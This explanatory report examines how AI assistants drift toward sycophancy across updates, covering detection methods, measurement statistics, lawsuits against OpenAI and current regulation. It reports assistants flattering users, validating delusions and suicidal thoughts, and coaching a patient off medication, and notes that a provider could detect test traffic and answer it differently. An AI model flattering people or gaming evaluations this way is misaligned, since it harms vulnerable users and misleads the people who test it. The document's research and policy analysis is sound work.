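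Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), describes a way to detect changes without them. They set the model's randomness to its minimum and look for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. The model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one token stops appearing. If the tie is exact, an unchanged model will still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens on all of them is about one in a thousand.

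This method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public changelog in which the provider Together AI said it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

Both methods would react as readily to new server software as to an increase in flattery, and neither suits an ordinary chat app, where users can't control the settings. They work best as low-effort checks that help researchers decide when to run a full sycophancy test.

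### Sycophancy across releases and long conversations

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reported mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. With more than 2,300 scores for each generation, the rise and fall are clear, although the effect is small by conventional standards. Comparing only the first and last generations would have shown no significant difference.

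Most earlier tests used single replies or short exchanges. *SPINE* (2026) uses 25-turn conversations in which each challenge responds to the model's last answer. The length of a test can change its result. Kirgis and colleagues found that in ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning of conversations and GPT-5 near the end. A five-turn test would probably have made GPT-4o look safer. In adaptive conversations, two versions of a model no longer receive identical messages, so researchers have to keep the simulated user and the opening prompts fixed.

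### A rise from 20 to 25 percent

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies of deployed models, including those by Chen and Kirgis, did not state the smallest change they could detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a finding of "no change" means the model stayed the same or changed too little for the study to detect.

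Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts, and the share of sycophantic replies rises from 20 to 25 percent after an update. If the two sets of replies are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/500 + 0.25 × 0.75/500) = 0.026

The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.2 to 10.2 percentage points, which includes zero. A test of this size would detect a real five-point rise only about 47 percent of the time. It would need about 1,090 prompts for each version to reach 80 percent power.

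Sending both versions the same prompts helps, because many prompts will get the same kind of reply each time. If a share b of the prompts switches from candid to sycophantic and a share c switches back, the variance of the difference is

(b + c − (b − c)²)/n

where n is the number of prompts. The interval is narrower when fewer replies switch.

| Comparison | 95% interval for the five-point rise | Prompts needed for 80% power |
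|---|---|---|
| Independent replies | −0.2 to 10.2 | 1,090 |
| Same prompts, 20% of replies switch | 1.1 to 8.9 | 620 |
| Same prompts, 10% of replies switch | 2.3 to 7.7 | 310 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Klem and Peters put the same prompts to consumer interfaces three times, and in 75.8 percent of cases all three runs got the same verdict on validation, softened criticism or framing. That implies two runs of an unchanged assistant would differ on about 16 percent of verdicts. At that rate, running each of the 500 prompts three times would narrow the interval to about 2.4 to 7.6 points.

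Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Tracking four kinds of sycophancy in four assistants would produce about 42 false alarms a year. A team could use a stricter threshold, but keeping the yearly risk for one weekly series near 5 percent would require more than twice as many prompts. It could also repeat any alarming result on fresh prompts. Two false alarms in a row would occur in only one week in 400, but if each test has 80 percent power, the team would detect a real rise on both tests only 64 percent of the time.

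The team should measure the baseline especially thoroughly, because if the first run happens to come out low, every later week will seem to show a rise. Like a company's long-term holdout, a good baseline also makes slow drift easier to detect, because the team can compare the latest version with the original answers.

### What can spoil the measurement

Human grading is slow, so most large studies use an AI model as the judge. If a new judge wrongly flags six more in every 100 candid replies as sycophantic, a measured rate of 20 percent will rise to about 25 percent even though the assistant has not changed. *ContextEcho* (2026), which studied how a model's manner drifts during long coding sessions, found that the size of the drift depended on the judge. Researchers can reduce the problem by saving every reply and rescoring them all whenever they change judges.

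Human ratings are an imperfect standard too, as Kirgis and colleagues' two human graders agreed only moderately from turn to turn, with a correlation of 0.41. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), validated on 877 people, offers a more careful starting point. It separates uncritical agreement from obsequiousness and excitement, which would help show whether an update changed an assistant's judgement or only its manner. Counting how often a model changes its answer is less reliable because, as *BASIL* (2025) notes, the user may have given it a good reason to change.

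Companies may train on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, which may make the model candid on the test but not elsewhere. Keeping the prompts secret helps only partly, since every run sends them to the company's servers. Testers could hold back some prompts and introduce them gradually, keeping enough old prompts in each round to compare the new results with earlier ones.

A provider could also recognise test traffic and answer it differently. An hourly message containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue in their log-probability study that such cheating would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and more damage to the provider's reputation than an undisclosed update. Realistic prompts from ordinary accounts would be harder to recognise, but companies' bot defences can interrupt automated testing of their apps.

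Even a perfect measurement of sycophancy would not show how many people came to harm.

### Real conversations and internal records

Benchmarks use invented or borrowed problems, so researchers also need evidence from actual use. The table compares the main options.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Anyone can repeat the same test on each version | Artificial users and possible training on the test |
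| Donated conversations | Real questions, with memory and the full app | Donors may be unusual, and chats reveal private matters |
| Researcher access | Large random samples of real use | The company usually sets the terms |
| Audit with internal data | Links between behaviour, ratings and release decisions | Requires the company's consent or legal power |

Donors gave written consent for their coding sessions to be used in *ContextEcho*, and the researchers replaced identifying details with placeholders. Anonymizing a conversation about a marriage is harder, because the story itself may identify a partner who never agreed to take part. Donors also use different versions and ask different questions, which makes their conversations hard to compare. With their permission, researchers could turn donated messages into a fixed set of prompts and replay them after each update.

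The largest studies of real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude have depended on the companies' cooperation. Much narrower access, which wouldn't expose anyone's conversations, could still help researchers track drift. With a dated log of changes to models, system instructions and routing, researchers would know when to test. Test accounts that work like the consumer app would let them test at scale, and access to retired versions for a year would let them check a suspected change.

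Outsiders would need internal data to tell whether a company gained from the drift. An auditor could compare each candidate model's sycophancy score with its A/B test results and the expert testers' written comments. Companies have little commercial reason to share these records, so auditors may get them only if audits are mandatory.

### Who would pay, and what would follow

Detecting that a model has changed is cheap. With the method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2026, checking an average endpoint in their sample every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. Measuring behaviour takes more money and much more labour. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran general benchmarks on five models four times a day, and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Seventeen undergraduate research assistants helped Kirgis and colleagues code their 56 conversations.

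*You've Changed* (2025), which tests for a changed model by comparing samples of its text, suggests that developers share the work of testing through community-run observatories. Firms that build on these models have good reason to pay for this, since an unexpected change can break their products. But they mainly need stability and accuracy, and might not pay for tests of how a chatbot handles a quarrel between sisters. Research grants could cover those tests for a few years, after which they might stop. A public body or a levy on large developers would provide steadier funding, provided the companies had no say over the prompts or what the tracker published.

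Researchers can reduce the work of detecting drift by sharing data. Klem and Peters released all 57,000 responses they collected, along with their collection software, so another team could repeat the test after a later update without building its own baseline.

Judging by the providers' replies to Chauvin and colleagues, reporting a finding privately may achieve little. An observatory could instead announce in advance what it will do when a second test confirms a rise. For example, it could give the company two weeks to respond, then publish the prompts, the size of the rise and its margin of error. Business customers could negotiate contracts that let them demand the previous version after such a finding. Regulators could use the date of the rise to request the test results and internal messages for a specific update. A company that kept the update after receiving the finding would also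 find it harder to claim later that it had not known.

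## Can lawsuits make agreeable behaviour unprofitable?

Lawsuits make harmful flattery expensive only if someone it hurt sues and can prove the case. The people suing OpenAI mostly allege deaths, delusions or violence. Someone like the restaurant owner, who might lose her savings after an assistant praised her plan, would have a much weaker claim. Litigation may therefore push a company to make its assistant safer in a crisis without making it less agreeable in everyday use.

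### What the Raine family has to prove

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against the company. The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and gave him instructions and encouragement that contributed to his death. OpenAI denies the allegations.

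The Raines make several legal claims against OpenAI. The first is design defect, which can apply even if a product works as intended. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The maker can be liable even if it was careful. Failure to warn covers undisclosed risks that the maker knew or could have known about. Negligence is a lack of reasonable care, for example in testing. A wrongful death claim allows relatives to recover their losses when one of these faults has killed someone. The family also accuses OpenAI of deceptive business practices.

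Plaintiffs have to connect sycophancy to the product's design, because a single bad reply could be an accident. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for their cases and the Raines' to be handled together. Their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among the features that allegedly fostered dependence, along with persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and an insistence on continuing the conversation.

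The strongest objection to this theory is that nobody programmed the replies. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. But a company can control a model's tendencies without predicting each sentence. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system instructions and restored an earlier version of its model, and it could also have changed how much weight training gave to thumbs ratings.

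Plaintiffs usually try to show that a safer design was feasible. An update can make this easier because the previous version already exists, and if the company ran an A/B test, it has results for both. The parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died in February 2026, allege that GPT-4o coached her off her medication. To argue that a safer design was feasible, they point out that OpenAI's Model Spec does not let users override its ban on reproducing copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. However, a firm rule against prescription advice is much easier to write than one against excessive agreement, because users are often right.

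Wan's parents may also have better evidence of what OpenAI knew. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't have contributed to his death. Wan died more than three months after Sam Altman publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users. OpenAI was still selling access to GPT-4o when she died, and withdrew it from ChatGPT the next day. Its spokesman called her death heartbreaking and said she had used a model the company has since discontinued.

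### Twelve cases before one judge

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 12 cases, including the Raines', coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Under coordination, one judge manages the stages that the cases share, so lawyers don't have to fight over the same documents in several counties. Murphy left out a thirteenth case because he had no information that its lawyers had given proper notice. He also suspended most proceedings until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination can save everyone money, but the family that sued first may have to move at the pace of the other cases.

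The order did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original petition involve deaths, two of them of minors. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, and it expects them to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two concern people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. No verdict against OpenAI had been reported by late October.

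Lawsuits may make OpenAI pay for harm to people who never used its chatbot, which user ratings would not record. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, federal judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue on 13 April 2026 because causing a user's suicide and causing a third party's death are not necessarily the same question.

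### Product, service or speech?

The most important early ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. According to the National Law Review, the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether chatbots are products as still open. The accounts differ partly because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go forward. The parties had settled by January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

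In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued, among other things, that ChatGPT, which it calls "a software-based service", is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge examined each disputed feature separately.

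National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) goes too far in predicting that the cases would be decided if a court accepted OpenAI's description. OpenAI would not be liable for a defective design that it had created carefully, but as a service provider it could still be liable for negligence or for deceiving its customers. The plaintiffs would have to prove more, and the company's internal warnings and skipped tests would matter more.

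The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to claims about sycophancy than to many other claims about chatbots. A court order to make an assistant agree with users less often would directly affect what it writes, unlike an order to check ages or remind users to take breaks. Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. Plaintiffs can respond that they object to training a model to win users' approval whatever their opinions, rather than to any particular opinion.

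Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. It looks like a weaker defence for OpenAI than for social media companies, because ChatGPT generates its own replies rather than hosting users' posts. OpenAI might still argue that a reply draws on other people's material or the user's prompts. Plaintiffs try to avoid the issue by suing over the product's design, an approach that has survived early challenges in some social media cases.

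### Did the flattery cause the harm?

In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI disputes causation. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributes the harm, at least partly, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the legal link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the death. Exceptions often depend on the victim's state of mind or on whether the defendant had a special duty to protect them.

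OpenAI will find it difficult to claim that nobody could foresee such conversations. It was already testing its models' answers about suicide, and it later reported explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among a small share of weekly users. But foreseeing the conversations does not prove that the replies caused a death. A jury may also divide responsibility. If it valued a loss at $5 million and found the user 40 percent at fault, California's rules would generally reduce the award to $3 million.

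Statistics on sycophancy can help show that agreement is risky, but they will rarely prove an individual case. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If an update raises a risk from r₀ to r₁ and nothing else is known about the person, the probability that the update caused that person's harm is roughly

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

This probability exceeds one half only if the risk has more than doubled. In the earlier hypothetical example, an update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.10 percent, so the probability would be only 30 percent for each affected user. With only the statistics as evidence, every one of them could lose their case, even though the company had harmed many people.

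Plaintiffs can also use chat logs, which preserve what the user wrote and how the assistant replied. A log might show the assistant talking the user out of doubts they had mentioned. This is better evidence than most victims of gradual harm have, but it can't show what the person would have done after a franker reply. Business Standard (2026) likewise notes that studies of sycophancy do not prove that it caused Wan's death.

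Many people would struggle to sue because of the kind of harm they suffered. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its product to be addictive, because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. Product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses. The restaurant owner would probably need to show that the company had deceived her or been negligent in some other recognised way. A person whose partner left after a chatbot called the relationship toxic might have no claim.

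### Consumer-protection suits

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties because they can sue over misleading claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable and alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If OpenAI's records support that allegation, they may help show who approved HH.

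Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

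OpenAI could respond to a deception claim by changing its advertising without changing the assistant. But the states are asking for orders that would change how ChatGPT interacts with young users, and for civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed, according to Geo News (2026). Other demands include age checks, better parental controls and ways to intervene when a conversation shows signs of a crisis. Although it has little to do with flattery, some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

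Penalties charged per violation could add up quickly. Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" أمام القضاء الأميركي* (2026) reports that Nebraska is seeking up to $50,000 for each violation of its child-protection laws, and Iowa up to $40,000 for each act of consumer fraud. At Iowa's maximum, 2,500 violations would cost $100 million. The total depends on whether a court counts each advertisement, each misled user or each conversation as a violation. A court could target the incentive more directly by taking back the profits, but a company that expects to be caught only half the time would still keep half its gain on average.

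OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. If true, that weakens the idea that most teenagers are hooked. But an average is almost no guide to the few whose families sue, who talk to a chatbot for hours.

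### What Meta's settlement suggests

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. Litigation over engagement can therefore cost a company far more than it gains from a single product update. The same sum would be about 45 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time.

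Even a small risk of such a settlement could therefore affect a company's decisions. If an update earned $200 million over two years, a 1.2 percent chance that keeping it would lead to an $18 billion settlement would outweigh the gain. But the company would compare the risk with and without the update. If the states would sue over children's data anyway, removing some flattery might barely reduce the expected legal cost.

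The comparison with Meta has other limits. The states' claims concerned young people, whereas sycophancy also affects adults, whom courts usually expect to take more responsibility for their choices. The states had also built their cases alongside thousands of other claims. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California had already found social media companies liable that March, giving Meta reason to fear the next trial. OpenAI has not faced a similar run of verdicts. A settlement also does not establish that engagement features broke the law, or show how much Meta would have paid over those features alone.

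OpenAI may be more exposed to lawsuits than Meta in one respect, because ChatGPT produces the flattering replies itself. Meta can rely on Section 230 because much of what harms people on Facebook or Instagram comes from other users.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles several questions still disputed in American courts. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states must adopt. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. But the directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product, so a developer might argue that a flattering reply is only information. A claimant would respond that the defect lies in the software that keeps producing such replies.

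The rules on updates are well suited to value drift. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but it loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer therefore could not defend a harmful change in June by proving that its assistant was safe in March. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release.

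Compensation covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. Someone who developed psychosis would not need a physical injury to claim, although they would in New York. But the directive doesn't cover loneliness without a recognised illness, a broken friendship or money lost in a failed restaurant. The claimant must also prove a causal link, though the directive provides some help. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

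These rules make claims easier to win, but European courts generally award much smaller sums than American juries do. It might therefore take many more successful claims under the directive to deter companies as much.

### When would the damages exceed the gain?

Suppose an update makes an assistant more flattering and earns an extra ten cents a year from each of 1 billion users, or $100 million. If one year of the drift leads to N claims, each with probability p of winning an award A, the expected cost is

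N × p × A

With 200 claims, a 20 percent chance that each succeeds and a $5 million award for each success, the company expects to pay $200 million and would lose money by keeping the update. With 50 claims, it expects to pay $50 million and would profit. The break-even point is 100 claims, or about one for every 10 million users. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out legal fees, lost customers and the cost of a fix.

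| Situation | Expected cost today | Result of keeping the update |
|---|---|---|
| 200 claims, paid now | $200 million | Loss |
| 200 claims, paid in eight years | $93 million | Small profit |
| 50 claims, paid now | $50 million | Profit |
| 50 claims, with awards doubled to punish the company | $100 million | Break-even |

The second row assumes that the company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year. Delay has a stronger effect on managers who expect to leave before the company pays damages, since the revenue arrives during their tenure.

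Harm that victims never sue over matters even more. Suppose the update seriously harms 500 people, each loss is worth $5 million, and one person in ten sues. The total harm is $2.5 billion. Fifty people sue, ten win, and the company pays $50 million, or 2 percent of the harm it caused. If the update earns $100 million, the company still profits, although the victims lose 25 times that amount. Many people never sue because they do not connect the harm with the assistant, and those who enjoyed the flattery may be the least likely to do so.

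A court could make up for missing claims by increasing the awards in successful cases. To make this company pay for all the harm, each award would have to be 50 times the victim's loss. American courts can award punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Even doubling the awards would remove the profit here, so punitive damages would still be enough to change the company's decision. But they usually require proof that the company consciously disregarded the danger, and a manager who sincerely misread an A/B test may not have done so.

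The calculation also treats the claims as independent, but the same legal question may decide many of them. If there is a 20 percent chance that courts accept the plaintiffs' theory in all 200 cases, the company will probably pay nothing but might pay $1 billion. The average is still $200 million. A company about to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was when the eight states sued, might correct the drift or settle early to avoid that risk. A small maker of companion apps with only $20 million in assets might do neither, because it could not lose more than that, and a 20 percent chance of bankruptcy would cost its owners $4 million on average.

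Insurance could weaken the incentive that lawsuits create, or make it take effect sooner. If a policy paid 80 percent of the claims and the premium stayed the same however the assistant behaved, the company's share of the $200 million would fall to $40 million, and it would keep the update. An insurer that raised the premium after a sycophantic update would restore the incentive, and the company would pay within a year instead of after a trial. The insurer would need a reliable measure of sycophancy, which independent trackers might supply.

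### The danger of knowing too much

Lawsuits can also discourage a company from checking whether its product causes harm. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If such a warning exists in writing, it could be the plaintiffs' best evidence. In the 50-claim example, suppose an internal test would raise each plaintiff's chance of winning from 20 to 40 percent. Expected damages would double to $100 million, so a company that did not intend to fix the problem would save an expected $50 million by not running the test.

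Monitoring can create the same kind of evidence. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier, and that leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to notify the police. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert the police. If the allegation is true, the families have good reason to sue, but a company that had never looked for dangerous conversations would have had no such warning for plaintiffs to cite.

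Companies that publicly admit their mistakes run a similar risk. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o's replies were excessively supportive, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with HH has been among the most useful evidence for outsiders, and its lawyers may advise it to publish less next time.

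Ignorance is only a partial defence, because a company can be negligent for failing to discover a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed. After the publicity over HH, a developer would struggle to argue that sycophancy was an obscure risk. A company that tests for the drift and corrects it also prevents later claims and can show a jury that it took care. Developers are most tempted to avoid testing when they expect to find harm and don't want to give up the revenue. Courts can order a developer to hand over the tests it has run, and Europe's directive penalises it for withholding them, but neither measure provides test results if the developer never ran the tests.

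## What do current rules and company promises require?

Unlike a lawsuit over past harm, a regulation can require a developer to test for sycophancy before each update. Rules that deal with engagement-improving drift would have to make someone look for it, let someone hold back an update that raises engagement metrics, and require a correction after release. Most current rules do none of this for adults. The closest is a California law that protects children, and most of its duties start in July 2027.

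### What OpenAI promised

On 2 May 2025, after withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions or rough measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, along with known limitations.

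OpenAI's promises don't specify how many testers must object, who weighs their objections against the A/B results, or who can overrule them. They also don't commit the company to withdrawing an update that turns out to be too agreeable.

Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI has evidently tested for sycophancy, because its launch post for GPT-5 gave the rate before and after. It also announced the small change that made GPT-5 warmer. But Kirgis and colleagues found an unannounced change in a model OpenAI offered to developers, which was supposed to behave like ChatGPT's. OpenAI's promise covered only ChatGPT, so the change did not necessarily break it.

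OpenAI's promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because the public may never learn about an update that the company holds back. Executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, but there is no evidence that those employees had found it too flattering.

Georgetown Law reviewed OpenAI's promises in July 2025 and concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept them. OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked what score a model needed for release, and whether OpenAI had told HH users that their conversations might raise safety concerns.

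Consumer-protection law gives a public promise some legal force, but a regulator would have to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, and its loose wording makes that difficult.

Other developers' commitments are less specific about releases or concern more extreme dangers. Anthropic's guidance for Claude discourages flattery but does not specify who may stop an update. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but only where it could cause severe, large-scale harm. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. An assistant that became slightly more agreeable would not reach Google's or Meta's threshold.

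### What the attorneys general demanded

The most detailed proposal for governing sycophancy is a letter that 42 state attorneys general (2025) sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers on 9 December 2025. They argued that companies may already be breaking state laws on defective products and unfair practices. They made 16 demands, including that companies should:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results
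- recall a product if they cannot stop dangerous outputs
- submit to independent audits that regulators can review
- let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish without the company's approval
- notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful outputs
- protect employees who raise concerns
- separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about safety.

A company that did all this would have to look for the drift and correct it. But the letter has no legal force of its own. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia signed the letter and have since sued OpenAI. California, which did not sign, has also sued, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls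 OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Some of the demands are also hard to apply. The letter calls for mandatory training for everyone who provides human feedback to a model. It counts thumbs ratings as human feedback, so a literal reading would require ChatGPT users to be trained before they could rate a response. The recall demand is more practical, since OpenAI restored an earlier model in about a day. But Altman had apparently also called that earlier model, GG, too sycophantic, so a recall rule would need to specify how good the replacement has to be.

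### Who can stop a release

The attorneys general also asked companies to name the executives responsible for sycophancy and product releases, and to judge staff on safety, not only on user growth or revenue. Both requests matter because a correction that benefits the company can still hurt the manager who orders it.

In the earlier example of a company with a million subscribers, correcting the drift cost $2.9 million and avoided $3.4 million in losses. Suppose the product manager's bonus is 1 percent of the change in subscription revenue. The drift brings in $2.4 million and drives away subscribers worth $0.6 million, so it adds $18,000 to her bonus. The other $2.8 million in expected losses, mostly from legal and regulatory risk, doesn't affect it. Correcting the drift would therefore save the company $0.5 million but reduce her bonus by $18,000.

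A company could add a sycophancy score to her targets, but then she would have a reason to choose easy test prompts. Staff outside her department should choose the prompts and do the scoring. They also need a manager who has no usage target, because a reviewer whose boss must raise daily users by 5 percent will find it hard to block an update that increases them.

How much evidence a reviewer needs to object to an update depends on what happens after the objection. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate updates are harmfully flattering, and expert testers object to 7 of those and to 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 7 of the 16 objections, or 44 percent, are correct. If each objection cancelled an update permanently, the company would lose nine harmless updates to stop seven harmful ones. If each objection only held the update for a week while staff compared the new version with the old one on several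 hundred prompts, the false alarms would delay nine harmless updates by a week each. Reviewers should be able to impose a short delay based on a suspicion, and the company can require stronger evidence before it cancels the update.

Someone senior must still be able to end the delay, or a single cautious tester could block every release. Requiring that person to write down the reason and send the board a copy would at least leave a record of who approved the launch and why.

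### Federal inquiries

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test their companion chatbots for harm before and after release. The recipients included OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and Character.AI's developer, but not Anthropic. The orders focus on children and teenagers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that they also cover internal governance, so the answers could show who weighs usage against harm at each company.

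The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct general studies, which have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders do not require a company to start testing or to change its assistant. DLA Piper says such studies often take years to produce a public report.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation that could lead to enforcement. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that it examines the risks that increasingly autonomous systems pose to consumers, and that the agency has not said whether it has found any violations. The investigation does not appear to focus mainly on flattery.

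The FTC has also proposed a theory of deception that could well apply to sycophancy. In July 2026 it sought comments on a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons, because people reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy (FTC, 2026). Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts likewise called the flattering chatbot "objective". If a hidden political slant can be deceptive, a hidden tilt toward whatever keeps people subscribed might be too. The FTC's announcement does not make this claim, and a developer could reply that it never chose the tilt.

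### Laws on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and must have a protocol for suicidal users. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) adds that operators must report on those protocols every year from 2027.

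An earlier draft of California's SB 243, analysed by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging increased engagement. A later draft would still have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Legislators removed these provisions before passing the bill, so the law does not require anyone to check whether an update made a chatbot more agreeable.

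New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, has the same gap. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. An assistant that praised every business plan it received could still comply with both states' laws.

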